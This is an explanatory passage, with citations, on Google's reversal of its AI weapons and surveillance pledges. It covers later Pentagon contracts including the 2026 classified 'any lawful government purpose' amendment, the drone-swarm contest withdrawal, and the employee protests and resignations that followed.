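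Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) was more specific about the products. In it, Amnesty researcher Matt Mahmoudi listed mass surveillance, software that generates targets, and drones for "semi-automated signature strikes", which are attacks on people whose behaviour fits a pattern, even if nobody knows who they are. The old clause clearly excluded a drone built for such strikes. Target-generation software would have led to the same argument over "directly facilitate" as Maven did, although choosing whom to attack is much closer to injury than tagging vehicles in a video. Mahmoudi asked Google to restore its commitments and governments to pass binding laws.

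Human Rights Watch argued that if a leading company can suddenly abandon its own red lines, voluntary guidelines cannot replace enforceable law. The two texts support this criticism best, because Google wrote, interpreted and deleted the list without anyone outside the company having a say. The same argument also weakens the case for restoring the list, since Google could delete it again.

Human Rights Watch said it was unclear how far Google had followed the old principles, but that workers had at least been able to cite them. Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons* gives an example from September 2022, when employees and Palestinian activists used the principles to argue against Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. Their argument did not stop the contract, but employees are in a stronger position when they can quote their employer's own promise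 than when they can only say they disagree, and the revision weakened that position.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Computer Weekly that the change was "not at all surprising", because Google already supplied the American military with cloud services. She was more concerned that Google felt able to make the change publicly without fearing a significant backlash. Technology companies once had to justify military work, but she observed that many now argued it was unethical to stay out.

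### An "overcorrection"

Many people in defence welcomed the change. Greg Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it "a fabulous decision and one that Google should have made years ago", because "helping to protect America is ethical". Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University who works on the ethics of AI, agreed that military and surveillance technology is not unethical in itself, and thought that supporting national security in the right way was arguably the ethical choice. He considered the original ban probably "overly zealous". Both men were quoted in Defense One's *What Google's return to defense AI means* (2025). An unnamed person familiar with Google's decision told the publication that the revision was a long-overdue correction to an "overcorrection", and that it was time to "turn the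 page on Maven once-and-for-all".

The Batch's editorial made the moral argument more fully. It said that democracies have a right to defend themselves, and that their citizens have a responsibility to support those who risk their lives to protect them. It argued that refusing to take part "doesn't make the risks go away", and that companies such as Palantir and Anduril had stepped in while Google held back.

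These are good arguments against the employees' 2018 demand that Google never build "warfare technology". They are weaker against the principles, which excluded only some military work. Someone who thinks a democracy's weapons can be ethical has reason to object to the weapons clause, but no obvious reason to object to the other three. Himmelreich's condition, that a company should support national security "in the right way", seems to require some limits. The word "overcorrection" better describes Google's decision on JEDI, which was more cautious than its principles required.

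Defense One also argued that by leaving Maven, Google had lost the chance to compete for "other important Pentagon IT contracts". JEDI is the obvious candidate, and if that is right, the pledges once kept Google from competing for a major contract, though it would probably have lost JEDI anyway. The loss of goodwill may have lasted longer. Tiku and De Vynck reported that investors and executives in Silicon Valley's defence sector still often cited the Maven protests as a turning point for the industry.

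Defense One added that the Maven affair had led the Pentagon to begin drafting its own AI ethics principles in 2019. The article considered these far more comprehensive than the principles of most technology companies. On this view, the Pentagon rather than any single company has to be the main regulator of how the American military uses AI. That would make Google's list less important, but it would also leave the limits to the Pentagon, which is Google's customer. The article left open whether the new administration would change the Pentagon's principles.

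Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had also relaxed their policies during 2024 to allow defence or intelligence work. According to Computer Weekly, however, those companies still said they did not allow their AI to harm humans. Google had gone from a stricter public position than most of its competitors to one with fewer stated limits.

### Concession or "toothless PR"?

Google employees filled the company's internal message board with sarcastic and defiant posts, according to HRKatha, a human resources news site. The fullest response from staff was *Google Goes Mask-Off* (2025), published on 11 February by No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign by Google and Amazon workers against Project Nimbus. It called the limits on military and surveillance technology "specific concessions" that executives had made because of the Maven protests, and said executives had betrayed their workers' trust by deleting the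 limits.

The group linked the deletion to Google's decision, announced the same week, to cut back its diversity programmes. It said an executive had explained internally that those cuts would protect government contracts, and it inferred that Google had changed the AI principles to win such contracts. The inference is plausible because Google was openly promoting its national security work, but the explanation the group cited did not mention AI.

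The group's most useful warning was that building custom AI for an army would involve Google's engineers much more directly in war and surveillance than selling it the tools that other customers get. Manyika and Hassabis had said they would take this distinction into account, but they had not promised to refuse any work because of it.

The same statement called Google's commitment to ethical work "always toothless PR". This is hard to reconcile with the charge of betrayal, since workers lose little when a company withdraws an empty gesture. The qualifiers in the 2018 list partly support the "toothless" description, but Google had said that the list would have kept it out of Maven, and Walker's explanation implies that the prohibitions were still inconvenient seven years later. The list seems to have provided weak but worthwhile protection. No Tech for Apartheid concluded that only mass action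 by workers could change Google's course, though it also recalled that Google had fired 50 people after sit-ins over Nimbus.

### The senators' questions

Three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Peter Welch, wrote to Pichai on 19 February. They complained that Google's post "made no reference to the removal of these long-standing commitments" and gave no guidance on which technologies the company would now refuse to build (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). They asked seven questions and requested written answers by 7 March.

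They first asked why Google had removed the limits. Drawing on three of the four old exclusions, they then asked whether Google was currently developing or deploying any AI that people could consider a weapon, that could be used for surveillance in violation of accepted norms, or that was likely to cause overall harm. If so, they wanted detailed descriptions, and they asked how Google would reduce the risks of any such projects in future. They also asked how Google would carry out its new promises on human oversight and testing. Finally, they asked whether it would consult workers, experts and affected communities before developing AI that conflicted with the 2018 principles.

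These questions were more useful than most of the public criticism because an answer would have shown whether Google had changed its policy or only its wording. Google does not appear to have published a reply, and three senators from the minority party could not force it to. It had already declined to answer the Washington Post's specific questions about its policies on weapons and surveillance. It also did not respond when Computer Weekly asked whether it would place any limits on the use of its AI in national security.

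## What military work did Google take before and after the change?

While its AI Principles still listed uses it would not pursue, Google won a share of the Pentagon's new cloud contract and sold cloud services to Israel. After deleting the list in 2025, it gave the Pentagon much wider access to its AI models but withdrew from a contest to build drone swarms.

### JWCC

The Pentagon at first expected to ask only Amazon and Microsoft to bid for JWCC, the replacement for JEDI. In November 2021 Kurian publicly asked for Google to be included. That month, according to The New York Times, he and Pichai told employees that Google could compete for the contract and limit itself to work that did not conflict with its AI Principles. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The four compete for individual orders, worth up to $9 billion in total, until 2028.

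Google was in a better position than in 2018. Its certifications had improved, and Kurian, who had come from Oracle, was keener on government business than Google had been during the Maven protests. But only the presence of several suppliers affected the ethical argument, because Google could now leave an objectionable order to a rival.

This arrangement also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the principles had any effect. Google withdrew from JEDI publicly, but it can ignore a single JWCC order without anyone noticing. It does not appear to have named any order that it turned down on principle.

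### Project Nimbus

Google's most disputed contract from these years is Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal signed in 2021 under which Google and Amazon supply cloud and AI services to the Israeli government. Google has maintained that Nimbus serves ordinary ministries under its usual terms and is not aimed at sensitive military work involving weapons or intelligence. Biddle (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the customers include Israel's military and its top weapons manufacturers. When Perrigo told Hassabis in 2025 that the American and Israeli militaries were buying DeepMind's technology, Hassabis defended working with governments and did not dispute the premise.

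TIME reported that DeepMind employees circulated a letter in 2024 arguing that "any involvement with military and weapon manufacturing" went against Google's stated principles. The letter overstated what Google had promised, since Pichai had said in 2018 that military work would continue. The employees had a stronger case under the exclusions on surveillance and human rights. Google still had a defence, because the human rights clause covered only technology whose purpose broke the law, and a general-purpose cloud can be used for many things.

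The defence is less convincing by the standard Google applied to JEDI. The Intercept reported in 2025 that Google knew before signing the Nimbus contract that it would have little control over how Israel used the technology. Google had given much the same uncertainty as a reason for not bidding to run the Pentagon's cloud, yet it accepted the risk with Israel under the same AI Principles.

### The July 2025 contract

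Five months after revising the principles, Google won a contract for military AI. On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to leading American AI companies (CDAO 2025). Google Cloud said its award had a $200 million ceiling, but the Pentagon set aside just under $2 million at signing, according to the award notice reproduced in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025). Google was to develop prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains" by July 2026.

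The Intercept sued for the paperwork and obtained over 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, found that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all agreed to build tools to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The possible uses included combat, intelligence and logistics. All four contracts also provided for the company and the Pentagon to share information with each other.

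Under the contracts, the companies would also help the Pentagon anticipate the dangers of future models through "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". The Intercept reported that Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubted the contracts' claim that AI companies were especially good at this.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of AI, told Biddle that the terms had engineers "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The contracts show that Google had agreed to do more than sell a finished product, which supports her claim of close collaboration. They support her claim about the systems' purpose less well, because they set out what the Pentagon wanted from four companies but do not show that Google's engineers built a targeting system. Under the distinction Manyika and Hassabis had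 drawn in February, building prototypes for an army looks closer to custom work than to general-purpose technology.

In December 2025 the Pentagon chose Google's Gemini AI for GenAI.mil, a platform for its roughly three million civilian and military employees, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said the software would help the military analyse video and imagery quickly, which had been the purpose of Project Maven.

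### "Any lawful government purpose"

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept terms allowing any lawful use of their models, according to Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. OpenAI and xAI accepted the terms. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google followed on 27 April by signing an amendment to its existing contract.

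The amendment lets the Pentagon run Gemini on classified networks, which the military uses for work such as mission planning and weapons targeting, as The Jerusalem Post noted. The Pentagon may use it for "any lawful government purpose". Both sides agree that, unless humans exercise "appropriate" oversight and control, Gemini "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, which covers choosing targets, or for mass surveillance within the United States. But Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The Tom's Hardware article *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* said the restrictions therefore did not look very solid.

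Legal experts similarly told Fortune that the wording imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon (Beatrice Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). The phrase "should not be used for" records what the two sides expect. It does not forbid anything, and Google cannot use it to block an operation.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said OpenAI's contract seemed to include "some kind of contractual guarantee" against certain forms of domestic surveillance, but he found no such guarantee in Google's. He also pointed to the clause on filters, which requires Google to remove any safeguard inside Gemini that stops the government from doing something lawful. Google therefore cannot use its software to enforce limits it did not get in the contract. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence,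 called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, and that other clauses might undermine its assurances.

That leaves the law as the main limit. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that American agencies can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which can amount to mass surveillance. The clause itself covers only domestic surveillance, so it does not protect people outside the United States. It can also be read as allowing mass surveillance at home if a human oversees it, and the contract does not let Google decide what oversight is "appropriate".

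Autonomous weapons are a more distant worry. A DeepMind researcher who opposed the agreement told Fortune that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone. He objected mainly to the precedent. He expected the same loose terms to apply later to more capable systems, when the terms would be harder to tighten.

### Google's defence

Google said it was giving the Pentagon access to its commercial models through an API, which lets other software send requests to them. A spokesperson said the arrangement did not include building custom models and called it "a responsible approach to supporting national security". The company also said it still opposed using AI without proper human oversight for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In a memo to staff, it said it "proudly" worked with the military.

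Turner found the reference to an API misleading. Ordinary API requests go to the supplier's servers, where the supplier can check them for abuse. Classified networks are not connected to Google's, so he guessed that Google would install Gemini on machines inside a military data centre. If he is right, Google will not see how the Pentagon uses the model. Employees had similarly argued in a letter to Pichai that "trust us" would be the only safeguard on such networks, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

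Hassabis gave his best-known defence of Google's military work a year before the agreement, when he told Perrigo that "nothing's changed" about the principles. In the same answer he said that the world had become "a much more dangerous place". He added that working with governments helps Google work with regulated industries such as banking and health care, a commercial reason that Google had not given in its official post.

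Hassabis also objects to fixed rules more generally. In remarks to his biographer that Turner quotes, he called it unrealistic to set firm limits long before anyone needs them, because "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". He preferred to build trust within Google and take part in decisions as they came up. Turner replied that the point of a principle is to commit yourself beforehand, so that you cannot talk yourself out of it under pressure. He argued that a person involved in those decisions faces the same pressure as a governance board, but with less transparency and a financial stake in the company.

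Hassabis has a point about rules in general, since the 2018 list drew some lines poorly. But his alternative, weighing benefits against harms case by case, requires Google to know what the cases are. Turner also made this objection, which seems the most damaging one. He noted that even the chief executive of Anthropic did not know what role, if any, its model Claude had played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

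### The price of refusing

Google could argue that refusing would have been dangerous. The Pentagon punished Anthropic by ordering the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products within six months, and by labelling it a "supply chain risk". A federal judge called the label "Orwellian" and blocked its enforcement, according to Tom's Hardware, but the case was still going on when Google signed. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023, speculated in 2025 that the company dropped its pledge on weapons because it feared the Trump administration would treat it badly, though he stressed that he had no inside information.

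On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight firms with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The others were Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, called the agreements a "counterstatement" to the dispute with Anthropic.

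The threat helps explain why Google signed, but not why it accepted weaker terms than OpenAI appears to have obtained from the Pentagon. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) also reported that Google's contract was more permissive than OpenAI's.

Turner had offered Google an alternative in a 25-page proposal. It would have barred Google's AI from helping to select and attack targets without human control over each engagement, and from turning bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. It would have allowed missile defence, logistics and most intelligence analysis. If the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use", Google would have asked to see the legal memos justifying each use and declined any use that failed its standards. Hassabis sent the proposal to senior policy staff, who Turner says never gave him an assessment.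 Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused such terms, but thinks Google could then have walked away.

### The drone contest

Google did turn down one military project during this period. On 11 February 2026, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its proposal had been among those selected. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported, based on records its journalists had seen, that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

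According to a longer version of the story, UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, software would have turned a commander's spoken word, such as "left", into instructions for the drone swarm. Later stages of the contest called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and for control from "launch to termination". The withdrawal disappointed several Google employees who had worked on the entry. A spokesperson said that Google wanted to focus on projects where its models were most effective, and did not address questions about the review.

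This is the best evidence that Google's review process still has some effect without the exclusion list. Google was also more cautious than Anthropic in one respect. Anthropic had applied to the same contest after deciding that its entry did not cross the company's red lines, but the Pentagon did not select it.

There are reasons to give this withdrawal limited weight. Google withdrew only after submitting a proposal, so either the review came late or an earlier one had approved the project. The contest was also an easy case, because a swarm designed to find and attack targets is close to what the old weapons clause described. Google was also less open about its ethics than it had been over JEDI. This time it cited only resources, perhaps because it was negotiating with the same customer over classified work.

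Turner welcomed the withdrawal but saw a limit to such reviews. Reviewers can reject a project described to them as a drone swarm. But under an agreement that allows any lawful use, the Pentagon does not have to tell them what it is doing with Gemini, and they can't reject uses it doesn't disclose.

### The protests of 2018 and 2026

On the day Google signed the classified agreement, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to reject it, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Over 20 of the signers were directors or vice presidents. The employees wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The letter later had about 1,000 signatures, compared with roughly 4,000 against Maven in 2018.

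The letter followed earlier protests that year. In February about 250 employees signed a petition that Turner organised, asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed basic red lines. EMARKETER's *Google's AI defense deal opens federal dollars, ignites ethical debate* reports that more than 900 signed a public pledge of solidarity with Anthropic in March. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic.

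Around a dozen employees had resigned over Maven, while the departures in 2026 were more spread out. Turner left on 9 June, as he recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, announced his resignation the same month, saying Google's management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*).

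Two more DeepMind researchers left in October. Sofia Liguori, who had joined in 2023 to work on making electricity grids more efficient, told Biddle that she could not stay at a company that would help kill people. She objected to both Nimbus and the Pentagon agreement. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was inadequate for military and classified work, and that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon deployed its AI. A Chinese account of the BBC's report, 王 (2026), *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work"), also includes Google's reply. The company said it reviewed all public-sector contracts through a consistent process that included its AI Principles, and that employees could raise concerns safely.

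Google had said in 2018 that it would not renew Maven, but in 2026 it kept the agreement, which it had never announced to its own staff. Turner learned of it from a group chat. DeepMind employees then tried to unionize with help from Britain's Communication Workers Union. They asked for an independent ethics body and the right to refuse work on moral grounds, according to Fortune (2026). Their wider campaign included plans for "research strikes".

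Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune she thought staff had lost influence because layoffs and cost-cutting had made them easier to replace, and because companies think AI may eventually do engineers' jobs. Technology workers were never well organised, because they had usually been treated well. Google also learned from Maven and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made protests harder to organise.

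Her account is convincing, particularly about the mailing lists, since news of Maven had spread on one. But the contracts also differed. Maven was a single project with an end date, so Google could satisfy its critics by letting it expire. The 2026 agreement covers a general-purpose model that the Pentagon already used widely, and Google had just seen what happened to a company that refused.

Employees still had some influence. Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google in March 2026 because it had dropped Maven, and the brief that Dean and others signed added to their doubts, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. The dispute was also hurting Google by August, when Hassabis stepped aside as DeepMind's chief executive. Company sources told Axios that low morale had helped delay Gemini 3.5 Pro by months, and Fortune listed the public fight over defence contracts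 among DeepMind's main problems that year.
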